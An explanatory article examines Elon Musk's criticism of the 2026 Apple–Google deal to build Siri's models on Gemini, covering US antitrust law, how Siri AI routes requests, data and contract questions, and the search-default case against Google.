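# Elon Musk's criticism of the Apple–Google Gemini deal as a concentration of power

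## What Musk said and what the claim can mean

On 12 January 2026 Apple and Google announced a multi-year agreement (the Gemini deal) under which Apple builds its AI models on Google's Gemini models. Those Apple models run Siri, the iPhone's voice assistant, among other things. Within hours Elon Musk, who heads Tesla and the AI company xAI, objected on X, the social network he owns, that the deal seemed to give Google too much power. His one-sentence objection can mean at least three things, and evidence that settles one may be irrelevant to the others.

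### The companies and their products

Apple makes the iPhone and its operating system, iOS. Siri comes with the device, and Apple Intelligence is the brand name for the AI features that Apple promised for 2024, many of which came late. Liedtke (2026) reported in *‘Apple Intelligence,’ powered by Gemini, marks a ‘major validation moment for Google’* that much of the package was still in development when the deal became public, and that Apple had conceded in 2025 that its overhaul of Siri would be delayed until 2026.

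Google, whose parent company is Alphabet, owns the dominant web search engine, the Chrome browser and Android, the operating system on most smartphones that Apple does not make. Google uses the name Gemini for both a family of foundation models and a public chatbot built on them. Foundation models are large AI models trained on broad data, on which developers can build many products. Apple's new Siri uses the Gemini models, but it is an Apple product built with Google technology, not the Gemini chatbot. Lovejoy (2026) explained this distinction in *Siri AI is powered by Gemini models, but is not Gemini*, after Apple showed the new assistant in June.

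Musk's xAI makes Grok, a chatbot that competes with Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT. At the time of the deal, Siri could pass questions to ChatGPT as an optional feature, but Apple's software did not include Grok. xAI has since become part of Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, and been renamed SpaceXAI. In October 2026 Musk said he would rename it SpaceXSI, according to Reuters' *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026).

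### The announcement and the reply

CNBC broke the news of the deal, and Apple and Google then released a joint statement, according to Engadget's *Apple's Siri AI will be powered by Gemini*. In the statement (Google, 2026), the companies announce a "multi-year collaboration" to base the next generation of Apple Foundation Models on Google's "Gemini models and cloud technology". They say these models will support future Apple Intelligence features, including a "more personalized Siri" due in 2026. According to the statement, Apple concluded after "careful evaluation" that Google's technology offers "the most capable foundation" for its models. The companies also say that Apple Intelligence will keep running on Apple's devices and on Private Cloud Compute, Apple's server system for requests that a device can't handle, under Apple's privacy standards.

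The statement gives no price or end date. It also doesn't specify whether Apple may use other companies' models, which matters more for Musk's complaint.

Google also posted the statement on X through its News from Google account, and Musk replied to that post. 9to5Mac's *Unsurprisingly, Elon Musk reacts poorly to Apple’s new Google Gemini deal* (2026) reports that he did so a couple of hours later. "This seems like an unreasonable concentration of power for Google," Musk wrote, "given that the also have Android and Chrome". Kollmann (2026), in *Elon Musk Slams Google, Apple Deal*, kept the typo "the" for "they", but most other outlets corrected it.

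Musk's one reason was that Google also has Android and Chrome, so the Gemini deal would give it too much power in total. His argument assumes that supplying the model under Siri gives Google a kind of power that can be added to the power of owning an operating system or a browser. Musk did not argue for that assumption, and most of the dispute over his claim is about whether it is true. He did not mention search, although a federal court had found in August 2024 that Google illegally maintained a monopoly there. He also did not use the words "monopoly", "antitrust" or "illegal", and he qualified his claim with "seems".

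Press accounts read more into Musk's sentence than it supports. eWeek's *Elon Musk Slams Apple-Google AI Deal as ‘Unreasonable’ Power Grab* (2026) said Musk called the deal a "dangerous expansion" of Google's influence, but that phrase is eWeek's own. 9to5Mac noted that some people took the post as a hint that xAI might build a phone, and others as a warning of a lawsuit. A lawsuit would have had a precedent, since xAI was already suing Apple and OpenAI over the ChatGPT arrangement. But heise's *AI models* pointed out that Musk did not say whether he or his companies would go to court over Gemini.

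In September 2025, the judge in the search case let Google keep paying Apple for search placement as long as the arrangement was not exclusive. Molla writes in *Tesla’s Elon Musk says AI deal with Apple gives Google “unreasonable concentration of power”* that the decision may have helped clear the way for the AI partnership. AppleInsider similarly guessed that the ruling let the two companies announce a new alliance with less fear of giving the Justice Department new grounds for complaint. Neither outlet got this explanation from the companies.

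Musk does not appear to have expanded on his sentence since, and Apple and Google do not appear to have answered it. MacRumors' *Elon Musk Reacts to Apple and Google Teaming on Gemini-Powered Siri* (2026) described a public response as unlikely and said one would be added if it came. More than two months later, the article did not include one.

Apple's executives said more about the deal, though not in reply to Musk. On 29 January, chief executive Tim Cook told investors to think of the new Siri as "a collaboration with Google" and said that Apple would continue some work of its own. He declined to disclose the terms, saying "we're not releasing the details of that," according to the transcript in MacRumors' *Apple Explains How Gemini-Powered Siri Will Work* (2026). In June, software chief Craig Federighi said that Apple uses "none of the models that Google deploys to its customers" and that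 users' requests stay private, as Bloomberg Government's *Apple Downplays Concerns Google AI Models Will Undermine Privacy* (2026) reported.

### What US antitrust law forbids

"Concentration of power" is not an offense in American law. A company may be very large, hold nearly all of a market, and charge what that position allows, as long as it gained and keeps that position lawfully. The Supreme Court affirmed this in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), reasoning that the prospect of monopoly profits helps draw companies into taking risks. Liability depends on a company's conduct, and the Sherman Act of 1890 describes the prohibited conduct in two short sections.

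Section 1 is about agreements. It forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade", so it needs at least two parties. Read literally it would outlaw most of commerce, since every contract restrains somebody, and since *Standard Oil* (1911) the Supreme Court has read it to cover only unreasonable restraints. Courts treat a few kinds of agreement, such as price-fixing between competitors, as unlawful without further inquiry. They weigh most others under what lawyers call the rule of reason, which the Supreme Court laid out in *Ohio v. American Express* (2018) as a sequence of burdens:

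1. The plaintiff must show that the agreement substantially harms competition in a defined market.
2. If the plaintiff does, the defendant must offer a reason for the agreement that benefits competition, such as a better product.
3. If the defendant does, the plaintiff must show that a less restrictive arrangement could have achieved the same benefit.

Apple's stated reason for choosing Google, that its models were the most capable, is the kind of justification a defendant would offer at the second step. Musk called Google's power "unreasonable", which sounds like this test, but courts applying the test ask whether a restraint of trade is unreasonable.

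Section 2 can apply to a company acting alone. It forbids monopolizing, attempting to monopolize and conspiring to monopolize. Under *United States v. Grinnell* (1966), monopolization requires monopoly power in a defined market and the willful acquisition or maintenance of that power by something other than a superior product, business acumen or luck. Under *Spectrum Sports v. McQuillan* (1993), attempted monopolization requires anticompetitive conduct, a specific intent to monopolize and a dangerous probability of success. Both offenses are tied to a particular market, so the finding that Google unlawfully kept its monopoly in search does not make it a monopolist in AI models. A plaintiff attacking the Gemini deal under Section 2 would have to prove that Google has monopoly power in some AI market, that it has a dangerous probability of gaining such power, or that the deal helps it keep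 its monopoly in search.

Four further terms describe how a contract between two willing companies can hurt a third.

*Distribution* means the ways a product reaches its users. For an AI assistant, these include operating systems, browsers, app stores and the assistant preinstalled on a phone.

A *default* is the option a device uses unless the user changes it, like the search engine in Apple's browser, Safari. eWeek expected Gemini to become the "default intelligence layer" for Siri. This is a looser use of the word, because a preset search engine gives users Google's own product under Google's name, while the model behind Siri appears to them as Siri.

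*Exclusive dealing* is a contract that keeps a partner from using or offering a rival's product. Even without an explicit ban, a payment that the partner loses as soon as it takes on a rival can have the same effect.

Exclusive dealing can cause *foreclosure*, which means that rivals lose access to a substantial share of the customers or distribution routes they need to compete. Suppose four phone makers each sell a quarter of all phones, and an AI developer pays one of them to carry no other assistant. Rivals lose access to up to a quarter of phone customers, and less if those customers can easily install a rival's app. If the developer signs three of the four phone makers, rivals are left competing for the last quarter and may never get enough users to fund a good product.

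Exclusive contracts are common and mostly lawful, but whether one is lawful depends heavily on how much of the market it ties up. In *Tampa Electric v. Nashville Coal* (1961), the Supreme Court upheld a contract that bound a utility to one coal supplier for twenty years, because it tied up less than 1% of the relevant coal market. In *United States v. Microsoft* (2001), the federal appeals court in Washington put the share usually needed for a Section 1 violation at roughly 40% or 50%, but added that a monopolist's exclusive contracts can violate Section 2 even at a lower share.

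### Three readings of "concentration of power"

Musk may have meant that Google will hold **too large a share of a market**. Moore partly interpreted him this way in *Elon Musk is right about Apple and Google AI deal*, a column in *The Independent*, warning that the deal could "cement" Google's dominance in another part of the technology industry, on top of search, advertising, maps and video.

Economists have a standard measure for concentration in this sense, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index. It takes each company's percentage share $s_i$ of a market, squares it, and adds up the squares:

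$$HHI = \sum_i s_i^2$$

On the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of companies' percentage market shares, ten equal companies score 1,000 and a pure monopoly scores 10,000. The US antitrust agencies' 2023 merger guidelines treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Those guidelines do not govern the Gemini deal, which is a contract and not a merger, but the index shows how much measured concentration depends on whether market share is assigned by assistant or by underlying model. In a hypothetical market, Google's assistant has 40% of use, Siri has 30%, and three others have 10% each. The index is 2,800 if each assistant's share is credited to the company that offers it. If Siri's share is credited to Google because Google supplies the model, the index rises to 5,200, even though nobody has switched assistants.

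Testing this reading requires first choosing a market, which could be models sold to device makers, assistants on phones, or chatbots in general. It then requires the market shares before and after the deal, and a rough estimate of how long they are likely to last. A high share for Google would mean much less if Apple could move to another supplier in a year.

**Control of the routes by which rivals reach users.** This reading best fits Musk's stated reason, because Android and Chrome are both such routes. Kollmann took him to mean that, with Gemini on the iPhone as well, Google would have a dominance across platforms "that no competitor can overcome". Android and iOS together run nearly all the world's smartphones, so if the deal did give Google a hold over the iPhone, a rival assistant would have few other ways to reach people on their phones.

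That condition is doubtful, because Apple controls the iPhone as a route to users and Google is a supplier. The answer depends partly on whether the contract bars Apple from using or promoting other models, or makes doing so expensive. Apple has not disclosed those terms. It also matters whether an iPhone owner can install Grok or ChatGPT, make it the default assistant, and give it the same access to apps and messages that Siri has. User behavior matters too, since an option that almost nobody uses does little for a rival.

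The claim can also mean that the deal gives Google power over Apple. Olson (2026), in *Apple is handing AI power to its rival Google*, argued that Apple risks relying too heavily on a competitor and giving it leverage. The relevant evidence is how good Apple's own models are without Gemini, how long a replacement would take, and what Google could ask for when the contract comes up for renewal. Google could have considerable power of this kind without shutting out any rival, although it might later use that power to do so.

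**Social or political power over what people see and do.** People ask assistants for facts and advice, and increasingly let them act on their behalf, so a company that shapes the assistants may shape many small decisions. Moore shifted to this reading midway through his column, moving from competition to "sinister megacorps" that control business and politics. *Our choice of AI assistant really matters, says Tony Fadell* (Lovejoy, 2026) describes a column in which Fadell, who led the creation of Apple's iPod, makes that argument from the user's perspective.

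Market shares are weak evidence here, because a company with a modest share could still sway what its users believe, and one with a huge share might supply a component without controlling how it behaves. It is more useful to know who trains the version of the model that Siri uses, who writes its instructions, who decides what it will refuse to answer, and whether Google can change any of this once Apple has the model. Federighi's remark that Apple uses none of the models Google gives its customers is relevant, and so is his assurance about private requests, because a company that never sees the questions learns little about the people asking them. Neither point settles whether models with a common origin favor the same views. Researchers could test that by putting the same contested questions to Siri, Gemini and unrelated assistants and checking whether the first two agree with each other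 more often than with the rest. The result would matter little under antitrust law, since the Sherman Act protects competition and covers influence over opinion only where a restraint of trade produces it.

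## What the deal gives Google and what Apple keeps

Musk was reacting to a two-paragraph statement about a product that nobody outside the two companies had seen. Apple showed it at its developer conference on 8 June 2026, published technical accounts the same day, and released it to the public on 14 September. Those accounts are fairly detailed about what Google supplies and where its control stops, but they include very little about the contract.

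### How Siri handles a request

Apple's new assistant, Siri AI, runs on five models, the third generation of Apple Foundation Models (AFM). Apple's June overview lists their sizes in parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and where each one runs.

| Model | What it is for | Where it runs |
|---|---|---|
| AFM 3 Core | Basic model with 3 billion parameters | On the device |
| AFM 3 Core Advanced | Siri's more expressive voices and dictation; 20 billion parameters, of which 1 to 4 billion are active at a time | On Apple's more powerful recent devices |
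| AFM 3 Cloud | Most server work | Private Cloud Compute, on Apple's chips |
| ADM 3 Cloud | Making and editing images | Private Cloud Compute, on Apple's chips |
| AFM 3 Cloud Pro | Complex reasoning and tasks in which the model uses other software | Private Cloud Compute, on NVIDIA chips in Google Cloud |

An iPhone owner might ask Siri to find the restaurant a friend recommended in a message, check whether it's open on Sundays, and add dinner to the calendar.

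1. The owner says "Hey Siri", presses the side button or swipes down from the top of the screen. All three open Apple's assistant, under Apple's name.
2. Apple's software on the phone, which Apple calls the system orchestrator, collects what the request needs. It can find the message through the Spotlight index, a searchable record of what is on the device, and it can look up available actions in what Apple calls the App Toolbox. In its press release on Siri AI, Apple (2026) says that both work entirely on the device.
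3. If the request is simple enough, a model on the phone deals with it and nothing goes to a server.
4. If it is too heavy for the phone, the phone encrypts the request and sends it to Private Cloud Compute, where AFM 3 Cloud does most of the work on Apple's own chips.
5. If it needs complex reasoning or a chain of actions, as this one might, it can go to AFM 3 Cloud Pro, which runs in Google's data centers.
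6. The server encrypts the answer and returns it to the phone, and the owner sees a reply from Siri.

Apple's overview describes only roughly which model handles which task. It does not include how the software chooses a model or what share of requests each model handles, so nobody outside the companies can tell how much of Siri's traffic passes through Google's data centers.

In January, Google and Apple said that Apple Intelligence would continue to run on Apple devices and Private Cloud Compute, which then consisted only of Apple's own servers. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* explains that in June, the company extended the system to Google's data centers, the first time it had run outside Apple's own. This is a change from what the January announcement seemed to promise, and the statement is still true only because "Private Cloud Compute" now includes servers at Google. InfoQ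 (2026) described the change as an expansion rather than a migration, since Apple's own servers keep running alongside Google's. Neither company has disclosed how much capacity Apple uses at Google, or in which regions.

Owning the data center gives Google only limited control. Google supplies the machines and a security chip called Titan, NVIDIA supplies the processors that run the model, and Apple supplies the software. Apple says it "retains complete control over PCC software" wherever the servers are, and that its devices will trust only software that Apple has cryptographically approved. If this works as described, Google could switch off its machines, but it could not change their software and still receive Siri requests.

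### Who made the models and who can change them

Descriptions of Google's part in Apple's models vary. In January, Apple and Google said that Apple would base its models on Gemini. In a June press release on Apple Intelligence, Apple (2026) called them "custom-built in collaboration with Google and its Gemini models". NVIDIA wrote that Apple and Google built them using the technologies behind Gemini. Engadget's *iOS 27 with Siri AI will be available on September 14* (2026) reported that Apple used Gemini models in training the ones behind Siri.

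MacStories' *The Third Generation of Apple’s Foundation Models and AFM Core Advanced* gives the most specific account. It says the cloud models are Apple's own, not Gemini models. It also says Apple trained them on proprietary data through reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by being rewarded for good answers, and then refined them with data from Google's most advanced models. This sounds like distillation, which means training one model on the output of a stronger one.

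If Apple distilled Gemini, it has finished models of its own and could in principle keep running them after the contract ends. They would become outdated, but Google couldn't withdraw them unless the contract gave it that right. If Apple instead started from a copy of Gemini and adapted it, its models contain Google's work directly, and Apple probably needs a continuing license. Apple's overview is consistent with both possibilities. It says all the models "shared a common initial foundation" before Apple specialized them, but doesn't identify that foundation.

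Some details suggest that Apple did much of the engineering. AFM 3 Core continues a line of small models that Apple already had. AFM 3 Cloud uses a refined version of a design that Apple introduced in 2025. AFM 3 Core Advanced uses a technique that Apple's researchers developed to keep most of the model's parameters in the phone's storage and load only the ones a request needs into working memory. The overview does not identify similar Apple contributions to AFM 3 Cloud Pro, the most capable of the five models and the one that runs at Google.

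Apple appears to decide what Siri will say or refuse to say. It has its own classification of sensitive content, adds separate guardrail models for different languages, and has native speakers test the results for failures. Google's influence would come earlier, through what the models learned from Gemini. Refining a model on another model's answers can pass on tendencies as well as abilities, and Apple may not notice all of those tendencies. It is not known whether this has happened with Siri.

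### What has shipped

Siri AI came out with iOS 27 on 14 September, at first only in English. Engadget's *Siri AI will be available in French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish* reported that those five languages would follow in October. Apple's newsroom announced more languages on 26 October.

The deal currently reaches only people with recent iPhones, and only in part of the world. Siri AI requires an iPhone 15 Pro, an iPhone 16 or later, and the most powerful on-device model requires even newer hardware. In June, Apple said it would leave out China while it worked through regulatory requirements there, and that iPhones and iPads in the EU would not get Siri AI at launch.

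### Money

Neither company has published a price. Bloomberg reported in November 2025, two months before the announcement, that Apple was planning to pay Google about $1 billion a year. That would be roughly 0.3% of Alphabet's 2024 revenue of about $350 billion.

The true figure may well be higher. The report came out seven months before Apple revealed that one of its models runs in Google Cloud, and it's unclear whether the $1 billion includes that hosting. InfoQ noted in July that the financial terms for hosting were also undisclosed. Apple also says it trained its models on "cloud TPU accelerators", which are AI chips that Google designs and rents out. Google may therefore be earning money from its technology, from training Apple's models and from running the largest one.

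The direction of the payment matters more to Musk's argument than the amount. Apple reportedly pays Google for Gemini, whereas Google pays Apple to be the default search engine, about $20 billion in 2022. The search payments give Apple a reason not to promote Google's rivals. Under the Gemini deal, Apple could add Claude or Grok to the iPhone without losing anything from Google, unless the contract commits it to a minimum volume or gives it a discount for loyalty. The companies have not said whether it does. They could also trade a concession in one agreement for a concession in the other, which outsiders would have trouble seeing.

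### User data

Under Apple's published terms, Google cannot read what people ask Siri. If it could, it could learn what they want and where the assistant fails them, and use both to improve Gemini. Apple says that Private Cloud Compute handles requests without storing users' personal data or making it accessible "to Apple or anyone else". Apple also says it doesn't train its foundation models on users' private data or on their interactions with its products.

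Promises like these are easier to believe about servers that Apple owns. For the ones in Google's data centers, Apple describes several technical barriers:

- Servers process a request without keeping it, and no administrator has special access to a machine while it is working.
- Before a phone sends anything, the server has to prove which software it is running. For components that an attacker could use to extract user data, the proof depends on hardware from at least two independent vendors, so Google could not forge it alone.
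- Apple keeps a permanent record of all the Google hardware in the system. Entries can be added but not removed, which makes it harder to slip in a doctored machine.
- Apple publishes the software for inspection and offers outside researchers access to live servers in a research mode.

The last of these makes the others more trustworthy than an ordinary privacy policy, since a researcher who caught Apple breaking its promise could show it. But the design is better documented than its operation, because Apple said the system would ramp up gradually to "the complete set of protections" over a summer preview period and postponed its updated security guide until later in the year.

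Google must still learn at least how many machines Apple needs and when they are busy. Siri AI can also look up current information online, and Apple's June press release doesn't name the search service Siri uses. If Siri sends some of those queries to Google, Google sees them, perhaps without knowing who asked. Google would gain less from this than from access to whole conversations, and no published evidence shows that it happens.

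### Reach and brand

The deal means many people will use Google's technology, but almost none of them will see Google's name. Apple's press release introducing Siri AI does not mention Google or Gemini. The companion release on Apple Intelligence mentions them once, far down the page, in a passage on architecture. An iPhone owner who likes the new Siri has no particular reason to install the Gemini app or to think better of Google.

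Supplying Gemini to Apple gives Google less control than owning Android or Chrome, the two products Musk named. On Android, Google can put its own assistant on the home screen, under its own name, and connect it to its other services. As Apple's supplier, Google makes none of those choices. Apple decides which button opens the assistant, which apps it can use, and which other products it recommends.

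In *iOS and iPadOS 27*, a long review, Viticci (2026) found Siri AI's strengths in the parts that Apple controls. It is built into the phone, draws on the user's personal context, and can act inside the apps people already use. Viticci thought the underlying models "subpar" and could not see Siri AI replacing ChatGPT for anything beyond simple questions. He is only one reviewer, and a demanding one who works with AI agents every day. Still, if people like Siri AI mostly for its integration, Apple holds most of the power that comes with its popularity.

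Google does gain from its reach in two ways. It can cite Apple's public praise of its technology to other customers. Images that people make or edit with Apple Intelligence also carry Google's hidden SynthID watermark, which identifies them as AI-made, and Apple's use of SynthID helps make it a standard. Neither gain keeps rivals away from iPhone users, though both may help Google sell to other companies.

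### Leverage over Apple

In a column published two days after Apple presented the new Siri, Olson worried that Apple will rely too much on a competitor and so give it leverage. Google would have that leverage as long as Apple found it hard to replace, even if Google saw no data and users never saw its name. Google could then ask for a higher price when the contract is up for renewal, reserve its best models for Android, or seek better terms in another negotiation with Apple.

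There is decent evidence that Apple needed help. Siri AI arrived after what Viticci counts as a two-year delay, and Apple's earlier models did worse than its new ones when Apple had human graders compare their answers side by side. For general text, the graders preferred the new AFM 3 Cloud on 64.7% of prompts and the 2025 server model on 8.7%, with no preference on the rest. For the basic on-device models, they preferred the new one on 45.6% of prompts and the old one on 23.3%.

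These figures are only a rough guide to how much Google's help improved Apple's models. The graders worked for Apple, and they compared this year's models with last year's. Apple says it also greatly scaled up its training between the two generations, which would have improved the models anyway. A fair test would compare the new models with ones that Apple trained using the same resources but without Google's help, and Apple has published no such comparison.

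Apple's results also give some idea of what the company would lose if Google stopped hosting AFM 3 Cloud Pro. In the same tests, that model raised overall satisfaction by roughly 10% for text and 14% for image understanding over AFM 3 Cloud, which runs on Apple's chips. Without it, most of Siri would keep working, but the assistant would get noticeably worse, and probably much worse at long, multi-step tasks, which an average over ordinary prompts hardly measures. Apple could also rent NVIDIA processors from another cloud company, though it would have to rebuild the security arrangements that rely on Google's hardware.

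The contract's length also limits Google's leverage, but outsiders don't know by how much because the companies have said only that the deal is "multi-year". If it lasts two years, Apple would have to negotiate again soon, possibly from a weak position. A term of five years or more would protect Apple for longer, but could tie it to Google's technology even if another company's became better.

The strongest argument against Google having lasting leverage is that Apple can turn to other suppliers. Bloomberg reported during 2025 that Apple was also considering models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The choice has not narrowed much since. Viticci counts four American companies at the frontier, all well ahead of Apple, which leaves three besides Google. Tim Cook, then chief executive, also told investors in January that Apple would continue some work of its own. Because Apple can train models of its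 own design and buy help from one of several competing laboratories, Google would find it difficult to press Apple for better terms.

Changing suppliers would still be expensive. Apple would have to retrain or replace five models, adapt them to its chips, test them in every language it supports and persuade users that Siri had not become worse. That might take a year or two, judging by how long the current version took, and Google could charge more because renewing would spare Apple that work. Olson's concern is reasonable if it means that Google will have more bargaining power at renewal than it had in January, but there is much less support for the idea that Apple cannot leave.

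### Other chatbots inside Siri

Apple could also reduce its reliance on Google, and Google's advantage over other AI companies, by letting users choose another company's AI. It already did this in a small way with ChatGPT, which users could also choose in iOS 26 instead of Apple's own tools for writing text and making images. That option survived the Gemini deal. *Siri AI app lets users easily switch between Siri and ChatGPT* (Mendes, 2026) showed that the new Siri app in the June test version starts with Siri but lets users switch to ChatGPT at any time.

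Reports in the spring described something much broader. Bloomberg's *Apple to Let Users Choose Rival AI Models Across iOS 27 Features* (2026), citing people with knowledge of the plans, reported in May that users would be able to choose from several outside models for text and images, and that Apple was working on a similar approach for Siri. According to MacRumors' *iOS 27 Will Let You Pick Claude or Gemini Instead of ChatGPT* (2026), any provider could take part by supporting a new feature called Extensions. Gadget Hacks' *iOS 27 Siri Third-Party AI Assistants Explained* listed Claude, Gemini, Copilot, Grok and Perplexity among the expected assistants. If that list was right, Musk's Grok stood to gain a place inside Siri less than a year after he complained about the deal.

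Apple then left the system out of its June presentation. The Next Web's *Why Apple built a third-party AI system for Siri* reported that the system would have given Claude and Gemini direct access to more than 1.5 billion active Apple devices. Older iPhones cannot run Apple Intelligence, so that number is too high for anything that depends on it, but even a fraction of those devices would be a very large new audience for a company that doesn't make phones.

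The code was still there in September, and it allowed more than the spring reports had described. Nicolas (2026) reported in *Siri-Unterbau* that a developer known as pdfu had found private interfaces in iOS 27 and its Mac counterpart. Some let an app add its own extension to Siri, and others let it replace the server model that Siri AI uses. AppleInsider's *Siri AI is built to be replaceable by Claude or ChatGPT* (2026) also concluded from the code that Apple had already set Siri up for users to swap in alternatives.

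Replacing Siri's server model would matter far more to a rival than a place in a menu. A chatbot offered alongside Siri has to win users away from an assistant that already opens with the side button and can read their messages. If it became Siri's server model instead, it might gain some of those advantages, depending on how much personal context Apple let it have. Anthropic or Musk's company could then compete, user by user, for the position Google holds under the Gemini deal.

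So far this is only a possibility. On 15 September, the day after the public release, Nicolas wrote that the interfaces were not open to the public. Apple can open them, restrict them to chosen partners or delete them, and it has not committed to any of these. ChatGPT is the only outside chatbot with a documented Siri integration. Grok users can install the Grok app, as they could before the deal.

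### Whether the contract is exclusive

Neither company has said that the contract is exclusive, and neither has published a term that rules out exclusivity. Since January, after signing with Google, Apple has continued to offer ChatGPT, Gemini's best-known competitor, inside the Siri app. This suggests that the agreement does not make Gemini the only outside AI on the iPhone, although Google may have chosen not to object.

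The contract could still give Google the sole right to help build Apple Foundation Models for some number of years, while leaving Apple free to offer other companies' chatbots. Such a clause would prevent Anthropic and OpenAI from supplying Siri's own models, but would still allow their chatbots on the iPhone. Code that lets an app replace Siri's server model suggests that Apple wants to allow alternatives, but engineers often build features that their company never releases, so the code is weak evidence of what the contract allows.

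### How good the evidence is for each channel

The public evidence is not enough to prove most of the power that Google might gain from the deal. The table separates claims that the companies have documented, claims that outsiders have reported or inferred, and claims that the published terms contradict.

| Channel | Documented | Reported or inferred | Contradicted by the published terms |
|---|---|---|---|
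| Money | Apple uses Google's technology and Google's cloud | Apple pays about $1 billion a year, possibly more with hosting and training | None |
| User data | Some requests run on machines in Google's data centers | Google can see how much capacity Apple uses, and perhaps some web queries | Google can read Siri requests or train Gemini on them |
| Reach and brand | Models built with Gemini's help run Siri on recent Apple devices | Siri may have picked up some of Gemini's habits | The Gemini chatbot becomes the iPhone's preset assistant |
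| Leverage | Google helped build all five models, and hosts the most capable one | Google can ask for better terms at renewal | Google can change the software behind Siri without Apple's approval |

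## How the search default deal gave Google power

Google has paid Apple for about two decades to be the preset search engine in Safari. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled in the search case, *United States v. Google*, that this deal and similar contracts with other companies had helped Google illegally keep a monopoly. The ruling is the best evidence that a place on the iPhone can give Google lasting power. How relevant it is to the Gemini deal depends on how the search payments produced that power.

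### What Google paid for

Apple first built Google search into Safari in 2002, without taking a share of the revenue. In 2005 Google agreed to share its advertising revenue from those searches in return for being the default search engine. In 2007 Apple wanted to let some Safari users choose between Google and Yahoo, but Google said it would not share revenue without default placement.

By 2022 Google was paying Apple about $20 billion a year, nearly twice the 2020 payment, which equaled 17.5% of Apple's operating profit. Apple received 36% of the revenue from Safari searches, a figure that became public when an economist testifying for Google mentioned it in open court. Google had similar contracts with Samsung and other phone makers, with mobile carriers, and with Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. In 2021 it paid these partners and Apple a total of $26.3 billion.

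iPhone owners could still pick Bing or DuckDuckGo in Safari's settings, but the contract barred Apple from presetting a different search engine, even just for Safari's private browsing mode. The court therefore treated the deal as exclusive, since a browser has only one default search engine and Google had bought that position.

### How the payments protected a monopoly

The court described a loop, which Mehta (2025) set out again in *United States v. Google LLC*, his later opinion on remedies:

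1. Google pays the companies that control browsers and phones to preset its search engine, and pays them in proportion to the advertising revenue that results.
2. Most people keep the search engine they find. In Microsoft's Edge browser, where Bing is the default, about 80% of searches go to Bing, compared with about 6% in the country as a whole. Google itself projected in 2020 that if Apple replaced it as the default, it would lose 60% to 80% of its searches on iPhones and iPads, and between $28.2 billion and $32.7 billion in net revenue.
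3. Each search gives Google a chance to sell ads and a record of what the user typed, clicked and ignored. Google uses these records at "every stage of the search process", from collecting web pages to ranking them. In 13 months it gathers as much of this data as Bing does in more than 17 years.
4. Better results attract more users, and better-aimed ads earn more per search. Google could also raise ad prices without losing advertisers to a rival, and it used the profits to pay for the next round of contracts.
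5. Rivals get too few searches to improve at the same rate, so they can't make a competitive bid for the default when the contracts come up for renewal.

The contracts covered about half of all US searches, and the Apple agreement alone covered 28%. Roughly another 20% came through Chrome that people had downloaded themselves, where Google is also the default. Only about 30% of searches began somewhere Google was not the default.

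Without the contracts, Google would have lost fewer searches than the half they covered, because many users would have chosen Google anyway. Google argued that the court should count only the searches that rivals would otherwise have won, but the court declined to require such an estimate, which would have meant modeling a hypothetical market without the contracts.

Google handled 80% of US searches in 2009, nearly 90% by 2020, and almost 95% on mobile devices. It was already dominant before the period for which the court held it liable, so the loop better explains how it kept its position than how it gained it. Mehta said in 2025 that the pull of defaults and the advantages of size "did not arise because of Google's exclusive dealing". They are features of the search market, and the contracts ensured that Google got most of the benefit.

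### Microsoft's offer to Apple

Microsoft has spent nearly $100 billion on search over two decades and tried several times to make Bing the default search engine in Safari. Around 2016, it offered Apple all of Bing's revenue from Safari searches. Apple stayed with Google, even though Google kept well over half of its own Safari revenue.

Apple had two reasons. Eddy Cue, the executive in charge of its services, considered Bing a worse search engine and testified that Microsoft could not have offered any price that would have changed the decision. The money was also less attractive than it looks. Let $R_B$ be what Bing would earn from Safari searches and $R_G$ what Google would earn. At the 36% rate, Apple does better with Microsoft's offer only if

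$$R_B > 0.36 \times R_G$$

If Google earned $100 from a group of iPhone owners, Apple received $36. To outbid Google without losing money, Bing would have had to earn more than $36 from the same people. But some of them would have gone back to Google, and Bing made less from each search by those who stayed. Apple expected to earn less by switching, and Bing could not offer more than 100% of its revenue unless it was willing to lose money on every search.

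Google took the episode as proof that it had won on merit, because Apple, the most demanding customer in the industry, had turned down a larger percentage for a better product. The government took it as evidence that nobody could compete for the contract any more. Both can be true, since Bing was worse and earned less per search partly because it had spent years with a small fraction of Google's searches and advertisers. The court concluded that Google faced no genuine competition for the defaults.

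Apple could also have built a search engine itself. It estimated in 2018 that it would lose more than $12 billion in revenue over the first five years after a break with Google, and the court found that the payments discouraged it from trying. Google replied that there was "zero evidence" that Apple would have entered the market if the agreement had been non-exclusive. That is a fair point about what Apple would have done, but receiving $20 billion a year for using Google's search engine still gave Apple a strong incentive not to build its own.

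### Why people keep a default

People may keep a default because they prefer it, because changing it is a nuisance, because they never think about it, or because they think poorly of an alternative they haven't tried. The first reason would support Google's account, and the others would help explain why Google was willing to pay so much. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) designed a field experiment to separate these reasons.

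In spring 2024 they recruited American desktop users through Prolific, an online survey panel, and had them install a browser extension that recorded which search engine they used. The main results cover 1,461 people who kept the extension for two months. About 96% of them were Google users at the start. The researchers divided these Google users at random into groups:

| Group | What the researchers did | Bing's share of the group's searches |
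|---|---|---|
| Control | Explained how to change bookmarks | About 1% |
| Active Choice | Asked them to choose a default and showed them how to set it | 1.9%, up from 0.7% |
| Switch Bonus | Offered $1, $10 or $25 to use Bing for two weeks, then asked them to choose again | 31%, 64% and 74% during the two weeks; 22% overall at the end |
| Default Change | Offered $10 to use Bing for two days, then left them alone | 73% during the two days; about 40% after four weeks |

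The Active Choice result supports Google. When the researchers made people think about which search engine to use and walked them through the settings, almost all of them stayed with Google, so the effort of switching was not keeping them there. Among the few Bing users in the study, the same exercise raised Google's share from 3.8% to 18%.

The Switch Bonus result is harder for Google to explain. People in this group also chose freely, with the same guidance, but only after the researchers had offered to pay them to use Bing for two weeks. Those who took the money and met its conditions were still making over a third of their searches on Bing at the end of the study. On a scale from −2 (Google is a lot better) to 2 (Bing is a lot better), people who accepted the $10 offer rated overall quality at −1.43 before trying Bing and moved 0.53 points toward Bing afterwards. In an exit survey, 66%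 of the Google users who had chosen to stay with Bing said it was better than they had expected, and 57% said they had got used to it.

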